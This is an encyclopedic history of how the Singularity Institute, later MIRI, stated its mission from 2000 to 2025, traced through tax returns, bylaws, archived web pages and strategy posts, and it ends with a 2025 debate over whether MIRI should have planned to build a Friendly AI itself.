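# How the mission statement of the Singularity Institute and MIRI changed, 2000 to 2025

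## The organisation and the documents that state its mission

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California. It does research and public outreach on the danger that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, will cause human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated it in the US state of Georgia on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The date comes from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology first written by Issa Rice. Yudkowsky had been writing about how to design a superhuman AI since 1998, and the founders wanted to hasten its arrival. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development. It is still the same legal body. Its tax return for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*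 (2025), lists 2000 as the year of formation and Georgia as the legal home, although the institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005.

In its early years the institute used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, quoted on a blog an institute definition that allowed for several routes to it: enhancing the human brain, linking brains directly to computers, or building AI. The word is an analogy with the centre of a black hole, where current physics breaks down. The institute held that our picture of the future breaks down in the same way once the future contains minds smarter than ours.

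The institute's chosen route was seed AI, an AI designed to understand and improve its own design, and so to grow beyond human ability. Friendly AI was its name for an AI whose goals are reliably benevolent, and also for the problem of building one. In a 2001 notice, which survives as Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky briefly defined both terms, describing Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence". Alignment is the later name for the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend or value. MIRI says that it turned to this problem in 2000–2003 and that the word was coined more than a decade later. A 2005 text can therefore be about alignment without containing the word, and a switch from "Friendly AI" to "alignment" does not necessarily mean that the aim changed.

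### Names, web addresses and the sale of the Singularity Summit

The institute's first website was at singinst.org, and the oldest surviving copy dates from 14 September 2000, seven weeks after the founding. From at least July 2011, singularity.org pointed visitors to pages on singinst.org. In the second half of June 2012, singinst.org began to redirect to singularity.org. By then most people, including the staff, shortened the organisation's name to "Singularity Institute".

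The institute sold both its short name and its new web address within about a year. Singularity University (2012), a separate organisation that taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies, announced on 6 December 2012 that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI and other future technologies that the institute had run since 2006. The purchase also covered the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org domain, so the institute needed a new name.

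Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, gave several reasons in the press release. He said that the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000, and that a new name would end the confusion between two organisations with "Singularity" in their names. The money would also help pay for technical research, for which the institute wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. He presented the sale to supporters as part of a larger change. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that twelve years of movement-building had produced enough supporters and potential researchers, and that a much larger share of the funds would now go to research. Most of the proceeds from the Summit were to go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, had already taken over the institute's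 training in rational thinking.

The institute had to drop its old name because of the sale, but it had separate reasons for choosing the new one, announced on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) reported market research in which researchers said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name. They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be general enough to allow for this. The institute took as its models university laboratories and bodies such as the Santa Fe Institute, whose names barely restrict what they do. It also liked that "MIRI" was easy to spell and suited a greater emphasis on technical research. Unlike the old name, which referred to the event that the founders had hoped to bring about, the new one was chosen to refer only to a field of study, so it is poor evidence of the institute's purpose in 2013 or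 since.

MIRI stayed at singularity.org for a few more weeks, then moved to intelligence.org in February 2013 after failing to get miri.org. By 4 August 2013 Singularity University was running singularity.org. The name change is well documented but has two dates. On its *Transparency and Financials* page, MIRI writes that it was the Singularity Institute "until February 2013", which fits the move to the new website better than the January announcement.

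### Four kinds of text

The institute states its mission in web pages, tax returns, bylaws and strategy documents. Different people write these for different readers and revise them on different schedules.

Staff write the web pages for donors, possible recruits, journalists and other curious readers. They can reword a page at any time without announcing it, so a change of mind can appear on the website sooner than in the other three kinds of document. However, they don't always update every page together. On its About page, updated in or after September 2025, MIRI calls for AI development to stop. On its Transparency page, revised recently enough to promise a financial report for "late 2025", MIRI still gave an aim from its years of technical research and argued for a theory of highly reliable AI agents. Outsiders repeat whichever version they find. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*,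 an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, with funding figures as of July 2022, describes the institute's mission in terms of formal tools for designing general-purpose AI systems, wording that matches none of the purposes on the tax returns.

Form 990 is the yearly return that most US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The institute has filed one for every year since 2000. Its early forms had a line for the organisation's "primary exempt purpose", and the present form has two places for a mission. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), a charity may use the summary on the first page to describe either its mission or its most significant activities that year. Part III is stricter. The charity must give the mission as it appears in its mission statement or as its governing body has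 otherwise adopted it, and must write "None" if the governing body has never adopted or ratified one. A mission entered in Part III therefore implies that the board approved one at some point, perhaps many years earlier.

An officer must sign the return, but an outside firm often prepares it. For 2024, Jitasa prepared MIRI's return and the chief financial officer signed it. The return goes to the IRS, but anyone may inspect a Form 990, and the IRS warns charities that some people have no other source of information about them. Even so, a preparer who has last year's return has good reason to copy the mission from it. That seems to have happened here. In its return for 2024, MIRI repeats the purpose it first reported for 2013, although by 2024 its strategy was to seek a worldwide halt. The year's activities, listed a few lines below, reflect most of this change, though the mission line does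 not. They include public outreach on extinction risk and a paper on verifying international agreements about AI development.

A charity's legal constitution consists of its bylaws and the articles of incorporation that create it. The board adopts them, usually with a lawyer's help, and state officials, courts and later boards read them. Lawyers tend to draft the purposes broadly so that they seldom need amending. For example, *How Purpose and Mission Interplay* (2002), guidance from the National Center for Family Philanthropy (NCFP), describes a donor called Tom who wants his foundation to support research into diabetes and arthritis. He and his lawyer leave the purposes in the governing document broad and unchanged, and adopt a separate, much narrower mission statement. Tom wanted the two texts to differ, and neither is out of date.

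The IRS requires a charity to report on Form 990 any significant amendment to its founding document or bylaws, and gives a change of mission as an example. If the board changes a policy by resolution without amending those documents, the charity need not report the change as an amendment. The charity may therefore have changed direction even if its return lists no amendment.

Strategy documents are the blog posts, newsletters and annual updates in which the leadership explains its plans to donors and fellow researchers. The executive director usually signs them, but other staff may help write them. Nate Soares published the November 2018 update, for example, which combined writing by various MIRI staff. Most of the reasons for each change appear in these documents, since tax forms have little room for them and web pages seldom record them. The documents are also meant to win support. Muehlhauser's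 December 2012 newsletter included an appeal for a matching fundraiser, and its account of the institute's past served that appeal.

### How a capture dates a wording

Web pages rarely carry the date of their last edit, so most dates for their wording come from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old pages. Programs called crawlers visit public pages and save copies, known as captures. Each capture's address includes the time it was saved, written as fourteen digits. The Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine* gives the example 20000229123340, which stands for 29 February 2000 at 12:33:40.

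For example, a capture of intelligence.org from 11 February 2013 has only a placeholder with the words "Coming soon...", while a capture from 28 February has the working site. MIRI therefore opened the site after the first capture and no later than the second, a window of seventeen days. This is consistent with MIRI's promise in January to open the new site before 5 March, and with its announcement post, *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013), which is dated 28 February. The post cannot narrow the window, because the site may have worked for days before the announcement.

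The same reasoning applies to a sentence on a page. If one capture lacks it and the next has it, the edit was made between the two. If the oldest capture of the page already has the sentence, the wording is first attested on that date but may be much older. The time between captures depends on how often crawlers visited the page, not on how long the change took. If a wording was added and removed between two visits, the captures don't record it.

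A page may be missing from the archive because crawlers did not know of it, a password blocked them, or the owner asked for its exclusion, so the lack of a capture does not prove that the page did not exist. When the archive has no copy of a linked page from the date that a reader is browsing, it substitutes the copy nearest in date, and if it has none, it may fetch the page from the live web. Someone who opens a home page from 2003 and clicks through to a statement of purpose may therefore be reading text from another year. The digits in the address show whether this has happened.

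Tax returns date a wording less precisely, because a charity completes its return after the year it covers has ended. A purpose "reported for 2013" comes from the return for that calendar year, but the wording may have been written later. MIRI's return for 2024, for example, is dated 7 November 2025, more than ten months after the year ended.

### Mission and strategy

An organisation's mission is the end it says it serves, and its strategy is the means it has chosen for now. Switching from bed nets to vaccines would be a change of strategy for a charity that exists to end malaria, but a change of mission for one that exists to distribute bed nets. MIRI went from trying to hasten smarter-than-human AI to seeking a halt. If its mission was always to make such AI turn out well for people, this was a change of strategy, because building it, studying it and asking governments to stop it could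 all be means to that end, chosen as the founders' beliefs about the danger changed. If its mission was to bring the Singularity about soon, the institute has reversed it.

Timelines labels mission and strategy events separately. Its "Mission" entries, for 2000, 2007, 2010 and 2013, are based on the tax returns. Its "Strategy" entries start in April 2013 and are based mostly on the institute's blog posts. By this account, the mission changed three times, last in 2013, and every later change was one of strategy. This result depends largely on the choice of source, since a chronology built from the website would show a change in the 2020s that does not appear in the mission line of the tax return.

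In the January 2013 announcement of its new name, the institute said its mission had stayed the same and described the changes under way as a transition in activities. Yet the purpose stated in its tax return for 2013 was worded differently from the one in its return for 2012. The mission could still have stayed the same if the board was updating the official wording to match what the staff already believed. But a claim of continuity is easy for a charity to make and reassures its donors, so it needs checking against the earlier wording.

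Later accounts of the founding conflict. In December 2012 Muehlhauser told the press that the institute began "to investigate the science and ethics of self-improving artificial intelligence". The Singularity Institute told supporters in that month's newsletter that it had argued since its founding in 2000 that such AI threatened human survival. MIRI says on its current About page that the founding goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky recognised the alignment problem sometime between 2000 and 2003. The two 2012 accounts make the founders sound more cautious than the current one does, and only texts from 2000 can show which is closer to the truth.

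## Hastening the Singularity and creating Friendly AI, 2000 to 2010

In its early texts, the institute aimed both to hasten the Singularity and to make the first smarter-than-human AI benevolent. Making an AI benevolent takes time, so the two aims conflict unless one believes that a very intelligent AI will be good by nature. Between 2000 and 2010 the institute gradually came to put benevolence first, though it still called for speed on a page of its website around 2011.

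### The Plan to Singularity

Before the institute existed, Yudkowsky argued for reaching the Singularity quickly. In *SITE* (2000), a mailing-list message of 1 January, he announced a plan for reaching it and gave 2010 as the target date, "assuming we get started soon". In the plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he wrote that 2005 would be better. He called this an "interventionist timeline", meaning that he was describing how to change the future rather than trying to predict it.

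Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He estimated that the deadline for getting a superhuman AI working first was 2010. He defined the goal as the existence of "at least one transhuman with enough power to prevent catastrophe", a role he intended for the AI, and he expected the seed AI to improve itself until it could "decide what to do next".

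So in January 2000 he was already worried about extinction, but he saw AI as the remedy. This fits MIRI's present account of its founding better than the more cautious account in the December 2012 newsletter. Still, one founder wrote the plan almost seven months before the institute was founded, so it doesn't establish what the institute later argued.

Yudkowsky doubted that a private team could move fast enough, so he wanted to start an industry. Volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, which would first be used commercially to help programmers find bugs and so cut the cost of software. If businesses adopted the architecture, as they had adopted Linux, their money and computing power would help develop a seed AI. A nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the first prototype and the final project. He expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers.

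He also wrote that supporters should be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed, and that the open-source project might have to move to Australia or China. He thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, an outcome MIRI now spends much of its effort trying to bring about.

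Much of the plan lasted eight months. On 1 September 2000, about five weeks after the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of it obsolete, according to Timelines. He explained in a note at the top that the institute might not need an industry, did not currently plan to work in the open, and now expected a private research team to design the seed AI in three stages. He now thought a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had supposed. None of the reasons he gave concerned the danger of AI. His aim stayed the same, and he kept the old method as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than expected. When he last edited the document, on 25 April 2001, he left in the invitation to help bring the Singularity about.

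One part of the plan went ahead anyway. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky had listed among the technologies needed for a seed AI. According to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of Wikipedia's entry on the institute, its analysts decided within a year that inventing a language to tackle AI only reflected ignorance of the underlying theory, and they quietly shelved Flare.

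### The first tax return and the 2001 announcement

The institute reported its purpose for 2000 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on Form 990-EZ, the short tax return for small charities. It used this wording every year until 2006. The statement included benevolence and the seed AI, but not speed or the Singularity.

Timelines lists this purpose under the founding date, 27 July 2000. But the return dates from 2001 at the earliest. Charities that report by calendar year normally file by mid-May, and a signature date would narrow down when the return was completed. In the spring of 2001 Yudkowsky was finishing *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length study of how to design benevolent goals. He released a draft on 18 April and the full version on 15 June. The word "Friendly" on the return may therefore reflect his thinking in 2001 rather than the founders' purpose the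 summer before.

The institute described itself differently to its supporters. On 8 April 2001, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that donations were now tax-deductible and that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon" (*SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, 2001). In a longer notice to the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation concerned mainly with nanotechnology, he gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI. Earlier in the notice, he named Friendly AI as one of three subjects the institute was analysing.

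He probably saw no conflict between the two descriptions, since a working Friendly seed AI would bring about the Singularity. He also wrote in the notice that the institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. That would be a waste of effort if any sufficiently intelligent AI became benevolent by itself, so by April 2001 he had at least begun to doubt that one would.

### From intelligence to morality

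MIRI gave its fullest explanation of the early hurry in a strategy post of January 2024. It wrote that the founders had wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The argument was roughly that a mind smarter than any human would understand right and wrong better than any human does, and would therefore do what is right. The first such AI would act well and have the power to prevent wars and cure diseases. In every year of delay, people would die whom the AI would have saved, so people should build it as soon as they could.

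The weak step in the argument is the assumption that an AI that understands what is right will do it. According to the 2005 Wikipedia entry, Yudkowsky particularly emphasised the claim in *Creating Friendly AI* that an AI would have no complex tendencies except those its programmers had painstakingly put in. By default, it would lack arrogance and the urge to compete, but also empathy and even the habit of philosophical reflection. When a clever person recognises that an act is cruel, some inherited feeling usually discourages them from doing it. An AI without that feeling could recognise the cruelty just as well and still act cruelly.

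The same claim removes a common reason to fear AI, because an AI without pride or resentment has no motive to rebel. This may be why writing the book did not immediately make Yudkowsky as alarmed as he later became. If an AI has only the goals that people give it, making it benevolent is a design problem, and in 2001 he thought he had made a good start on it. Transhumanists and futurists, who hoped that technology would greatly extend human abilities, received the book warmly.

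Yudkowsky seems to have given up the old premise over several years. Timelines dates his "naturalistic awakening", a phrase from his later autobiographical posts, to between 2000 and 2003, and describes it as the realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. On his personal website, he now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier completely obsolete. That includes both the plan of 2000 and *Creating Friendly AI*, so he evidently regards the book as only a step towards his later views.

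After he gave up the premise, he could no longer assume that speed was safe, but he still had other reasons to want it. People were dying each year of diseases that a benevolent AI might cure, and someone else might build something terrible first. This helps to explain why the institute kept talking about acceleration after it took up Friendly AI.

### "To accelerate the arrival of the Singularity"

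The institute's website called for speed most plainly when it said the institute existed to carry out the mission of "the Singularity-aware", which was "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" so that people would enjoy its benefits sooner. This was only the first item on a list. Further down the page, the institute argued that a well-supported effort with a strong vision might bring the transition a few years earlier and so save millions of people who would otherwise have died.

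The sentence probably went online on 1 October 2002, when Yudkowsky (2002), in *Major site upgrade at singinst.org*, announced a batch of new pages, including "Why Work Toward the Singularity". This date is inferred from how well that page's title fits the argument, not from a dated capture. If the inference is right, the institute published its clearest call for speed more than a year after *Creating Friendly AI*, in what the 2005 Wikipedia entry lists as one of the institute's two main introductory pieces.

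In the spring of 2004 the institute still described itself in both ways. On 26 April the blogger Nova copied its description of itself as a charity "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Three weeks later, under a new executive director, the institute sent out its first bulletin. *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute* (Emerson, 2004) described it as a nonprofit "for the pursuit of Friendly AI and responsible intelligence enhancement".

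The bulletin also gives both aims in an answer to a frequent question. The institute reasoned that AI would probably arrive before brain-computer interfaces, so the way to accelerate the Singularity was to accelerate AI, and the way to protect the Singularity's "integrity" was to protect the integrity of AI, which meant Friendly AI.

In its plan of work, however, the institute put benevolence first. It wanted to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle the whole range of intellectual tasks. It reported that its design framework was close to completion but much work remained on the theory of Friendliness. It said it would not start any project with "a major potential for existential risk" (a risk to humanity's survival) until someone had proved that the net result would be positive for all of humanity. It sought donors to match up to $10,000 in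 gifts towards a subsistence salary for Yudkowsky so that he could continue working on the theory.

Taken literally, this policy is very strict and might have ruled out building anything for decades. In 2004 the staff were willing to wait for the theory, but they hoped the wait would be short and don't seem to have expected it to last decades. They were already recruiting programmers, had two confirmed members of the development team, and thought suitable volunteers might start work immediately.

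The longevity blog Fight Aging! covered the institute's 2006 conference in a post titled *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. In a comment, one reader asked why people who dreaded the Singularity spent so much time and energy accelerating it if it was more likely than not to be a disaster. The reader knew the usual reply, which is that the sooner a group that cares about Friendly AI succeeds, the less likely a careless group is to get there first. The reader was not convinced, and thought it unclear whether hastening or postponing the Singularity gave better odds.

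The reply has the same form as Yudkowsky's argument of January 2000, with careless AI developers in place of nanotechnological weapons. It is weaker than the original because a group racing against other AI developers needs a realistic chance of beating them, and anything it publishes could help them. Yudkowsky first planned to share his AI research freely, which a group could do if it were racing only against nanotechnology.

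The "accelerate" sentence stayed on the institute's website long after the staff had stopped believing it. A reader of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, thought it too "gung-ho" for the rest of the institute's website and emailed the institute, which replied that the sentence was out of date and did not accurately reflect its position. The reader then argued in a LessWrong post that prospective donors look for reasons to keep their money, and that they would find one in an organisation that hopes to shape the future of humanity but can't keep its website up to date.

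One commenter defended the sentence, arguing that "Singularity" had tacitly meant a good Singularity and that the sentence sounded reckless only because the institute had since taught people to think of bad ones. Another pointed to the lines about reaching the Singularity a few years earlier, which do read like a plain argument for haste. A staff member agreed that parts of the site were out of date, asked for a list of the pages that needed changing, and offered to correct them. The reader later volunteered for the institute.

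The exchange probably took place between May 2011 and the middle of 2012. The reader mentioned an interview with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky published his conversation with the institute's staff on 30 April 2011. The staff member was still using a singinst.org email address, and the institute began to redirect that domain in June 2012. If the sentence dates from October 2002, it was online for more than eight years. The offer to correct it suggests it did not last much longer.

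### Dating the turn

Later accounts differ on when the institute changed course. On its About page, MIRI dates Yudkowsky's own shift to 2000–2003, and in its January 2024 post it dates the institute's shift to around 2003. According to an older version of Wikipedia's entry on MIRI, the institute began focusing on the risks of AI only in 2005.

These dates partly refer to different events. By April 2001, when he announced the institute's tax-exempt status, Yudkowsky was treating benevolence as something that people would have to design. By May 2004, the institute had made a theory of Friendliness a condition for building anything. A shift around 2003 is consistent with both.

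The date of 2005 looks too late. The policy in the 2004 bulletin already addressed the risk from the institute's own project. By November 2005, Wikipedia described the institute's goal as developing a theory of Friendly AI and implementing it in software, and its donors as people who saw rogue AI as a greater threat than weapons of mass destruction. The 2005 date may reflect when the institute became more visible on the subject. That year it gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere, and Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection published in 2008.

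### The tax purposes of 2007 and 2010

The institute changed the purpose on its tax return twice in these years. Timelines reproduces all three wordings.

| Tax years | What the institute would create or develop | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Nothing further |
| 2007–2009 | "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support new research; foster a research community focused on AGI and on "Safe and Friendly" AI |
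| 2010–2012 | "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Support new research; foster a research community focused on safe AGI; improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology in other ways |

In 2007 the institute began calling its own planned AI "safe" and "stable" instead of "Friendly". This is arguably a lower standard, because an AI can be safe by doing no harm, whereas a Friendly one has to have good goals. "Stable" presumably refers to the danger that an AI's goals might change as it rewrites itself.

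The larger addition was the research community. Its subjects were to include AGI as such, with no condition about safety. Nothing else in the three purposes comes as close to encouraging faster progress in general.

No document gives a reason for the 2007 wording, but a change of staff may explain it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had co-edited a book on artificial general intelligence (AGI), became the institute's director of research that year. In 2008 a grant from the institute helped to start OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that Goertzel led, and his company Novamente donated much of the code. Eleven interns worked on it that summer, paid through a Google programme. Funding open AGI work by outsiders gave the institute a reason to include a research community in its stated purpose. The institute also returned, for a time, to something like the open-source method that Yudkowsky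 had dropped in September 2000.

The 2010 mission statement put less emphasis on building AI. The institute would now develop "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI rather than the AI itself. "Particulars" is vague enough to include some construction, but theory comes first. The research community was now to focus on safe AGI rather than AGI in general, and the word "Friendly" was gone. The reason for the changes again has to be inferred. Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010, after the institute had moved away from OpenCog, and the new wording is consistent with the institute no longer having an AGI project to support.

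The 2010 purpose also adds a final clause, to "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances". This is the broadest aim in any of the three, and would cover work on dangers unrelated to AI. Yudkowsky was also concerned with human survival in January 2000, when he wanted AI quickly to protect people from nanotechnology, but by 2010 the institute counted AI among the dangers.

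*Singularity Summit*, a blog post by the charity evaluator GiveWell on 29 June 2010, already described the institute's mission as "lowering the risks" of creating AI that far surpasses human abilities. The return for 2010 was still at least six months away, so the concern with risk that GiveWell described came before the new wording.

The institute did not mention speed in any of the three purposes it stated on its tax returns. The evidence for MIRI's present account of its founding goal therefore comes from Yudkowsky's plan and the old website. The returns do show the institute's retreat from building an AI itself. It retreated further in 2011, when it gave its mission as ensuring that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", whoever created it.

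## Ensuring a positive impact, 2011 to 2019

In its *Strategic Plan*, published in August 2011, the Singularity Institute gave its new mission as "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". On most of its earlier tax returns, it had said that it would create or develop an AI. It would have failed at that purpose if someone else had built one first. Under the new wording, the institute could fulfil its mission even if, for example, a university laboratory used its research to build the first smarter-than-human AI, as long as the AI turned out well.

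The new mission was also more demanding than creating a Friendly AI, which required the institute to get only one project right. To ensure a good outcome, it had to influence every project that might succeed first, or succeed first itself. It could still build an AI, but as a means to that outcome rather than as its purpose. The wording also implies that someone will create such an intelligence. In a June 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that he thought machine superintelligence was "probably inevitable".

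### The Strategic Plan

The staff listed three core strategies in the plan: solving open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, attracting people and money, and running the organisation better. None of them involved building an AI. Much of the research strategy was about finding researchers at universities, programming contests and mathematics olympiads.

The institute announced the plan in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), which described the release as part of "an overall effort to increase transparency" and invited comments from supporters. The announcement uses a name that the institute adopted only in 2013, so someone has edited it since. In the plan, the institute promised to publish its tax returns and audited accounts, adopt policies on whistleblowing and conflicts of interest, and find five independent board members. It had a recent reason to reassure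 donors, since two former employees stole $118,803 from it in 2009, according to Timelines.

The institute did not explain why it had reworded its mission. It kept using its 2010 purpose, to develop the theory of a safe self-improving AI, on its tax returns for 2011 and 2012. It therefore had two official missions for more than a year. MIRI later marked the plan as obsolete and referred readers to its priorities for 2013.

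### Karnofsky's critique

On 11 May 2012, Holden Karnofsky published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)" on LessWrong, explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He doubted the organisation was competent. He also thought it had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts on the world to reach a goal, and a tool, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. Google Maps, for example, proposes a route but does not drive the car. If very capable AI could be a tool, the world might not need the kind of Friendly AI the institute wanted.

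Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or mistaken in ways that the institute had never clearly explained in writing. He counted the objection about tools among the mistaken ones. He also described comprehensive changes under way at the institute, and said it could have learned basics such as having a strategic plan from a beginners' guide to running a nonprofit. When he became executive director and called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky responded to the objection about tools, arguing that the mathematics of a safe tool would be not much easier to get right than that of a safe agent.

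The critique cannot have caused the change from "create" to "ensure", because the institute had made that change nine months earlier. Karnofsky had been questioning its staff since February 2011, so his earlier doubts may have encouraged the transparency measures in the plan, but this is a guess. The critique could also have influenced the 2013 bylaws, but no known document connects the two, and Muehlhauser mentioned only a disagreement with Yudkowsky when he explained the wording of the bylaws.

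### The bylaws of 2013

MIRI updated its bylaws in early 2013, at about the time it took its present name. Muehlhauser quoted the new text in a footnote to his June post. MIRI now existed "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", and it had four charitable purposes:

- (a) to do research relevant to that outcome;
- (b) to raise awareness of the issue;
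- (c) to give advice to researchers, leaders and the general public in any country;
- (d) "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

MIRI had also replaced "benefits society" with "has a positive impact", which doesn't specify who benefits. It gave no reason for this change either, but the new phrase suits the argument of Muehlhauser's post, which was about the very distant future. He drew on the doctoral dissertation of Nick Beckstead, who argued that what matters most is how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years.

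On this view, speed matters much less than the institute's founders thought. If people could live well for billions of years, getting the benefits of AI a few years sooner would add very little to the total, while a catastrophe this century would destroy nearly all of it. Muehlhauser concluded that, on Beckstead's assumptions, reducing the risk of extinction was much more important than speeding up development, which might even increase that risk. The institute had argued for haste on its old website by counting the people who would die during each year of delay. Muehlhauser also counted the people who might live later, who could be far more numerous.

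Muehlhauser called the mission statement a compromise between himself and Yudkowsky. He wanted humanity in general to create Friendly AI and was less confident than Yudkowsky that MIRI should attempt it. He wrote that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI doing it, "or at least, a functional equivalent". Muehlhauser hoped that neither would have to. He noted that few people gave a nonprofit much chance of building the first AI. But he felt he had to remain open to the possibility, because he feared that the world's elites would take the problem seriously only when it was almost too late to work out the mathematics.

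Both men could accept clause (d) because of the words "as necessary". Muehlhauser could treat the clause as a last resort. Yudkowsky expected nobody else to do the job properly, so he could read it as describing what MIRI would probably have to do. The bylaws do not specify when building an AI becomes necessary or who decides.

In the rest of the clause, "stable" comes from the 2007 purpose, and "humane" returns to the good intentions that the institute had asked for with the word "Friendly". "Implement" can only mean building a working system. In 2013 MIRI therefore kept its original purpose as the last of four items, and the only conditional one.

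### Whether MIRI should build the AI itself

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Karnofsky and two Stanford researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript the following January. In it, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the friendliness of AI and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it".

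Yudkowsky had research in mind for the near future, although his statement sounds like a return to the purpose of 2000, because he went straight on to a strategy of finding people who could map the theoretical problems and the money to pay them. He later added that the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". He expected success to come from some project far more concerned about safety than any AI project was then. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it, so the wording may not be exactly his.

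Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or produce research for anyone to use. The answer depended largely on whether developers could add safety to an AI after they had designed it. Yudkowsky had little hope that MIRI could approach "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project's builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the beginning.

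His first reason was that an AI that rewrites itself can make an error that permanently changes its goals, so each rewrite is a possible critical failure. His second was that testing would not reliably catch such errors, because once superintelligent, the AI would be operating in conditions that no earlier test had covered. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, on which the more technical work people did on safety, the later they could add the results to a design. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because nobody fully understood some of its parts, such as a visual system. Yudkowsky was mostly content to use such parts, as long as they did not control how the AI modified itself. He did not think anyone could add a Friendly design to a complete system.

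If Steinhardt was right, MIRI could fulfil its mission by publishing research and might never need clause (d). Yudkowsky's view implied that published research would do little for developers who had ignored safety until late, and that MIRI or a group much like it would have to build the AI.

### The later argument over the plan

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* on LessWrong, argued that MIRI should not have planned, in about 2013, to build a "world-altering Friendly AI", even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. Dai's reasons were that MIRI was relying on its own untested theory of ethics, and that a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden safety problem. In Dai's view, the plan was pointless because a careful team would never switch the AI on, and switching it on anyway would be reckless.

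Dai also objected that success would have given a small group enormous power, and that most people would not have trusted MIRI with it had they known about the plan. Dai thought it was foreseeable that the plan would draw rivals such as DeepMind and OpenAI into the race, and that anyone calling for a pause would then struggle to be heard.

Not all of this is hindsight, since Dai had urged the institute in 2004 to put more of its resources into warning about unsafe AI and exploring alternatives such as enhancing human intelligence. In a 2013 post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai doubted that any team would find fully correct answers to so many different philosophical problems.

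Steven Byrnes described his reply to the 2025 post as three parts honest opinion and one part devil's advocacy. He doubted that the plan had much to do with the race. He guessed that DeepMind's founders had expected MIRI to fail, and that Yudkowsky's public warnings about powerful AI might have drawn more people into the field than his wish to build one. Byrnes accepted that the remaining problems were very bad but thought that any project building a superintelligence would have them. In his view, MIRI's supporters had always considered the plan terrible but better than the alternatives, so a critic needed to offer something better.

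This reply assumes that someone was going to build a superintelligence anyway, and MIRI had made the same assumption in its mission statement. If governments could prevent everyone from building one, Dai's objections about power and consent would count heavily against MIRI's plan. As an alternative, Dai proposed delaying AI while using embryo selection or cloning to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work on the problem. Byrnes answered that today's geniuses mostly do not work on making AI safe, so having more of them might only speed everything up.

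Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether MIRI had ever had such a plan. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade. As he remembered it, they were trying to make progress on alignment, build up a public research field and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He conceded that this might have been different during the years when MIRI kept most of its research confidential. After talking to him, Dai removed a phrase about using the AI "to take over the world" from the post.

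Another commenter in the thread quoted a video of Yudkowsky that was first hosted online in 2011 but may have been recorded earlier. In it, he said that his job was to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then "actually build one". He said the institute was founded because someone had to do this, and "'Someone' is us". The video leaves little doubt about what Yudkowsky intended when he recorded it. It is weaker evidence of what MIRI as a whole intended in 2013, when the executive director hoped to avoid such a project and the bylaws allowed it only if necessary.

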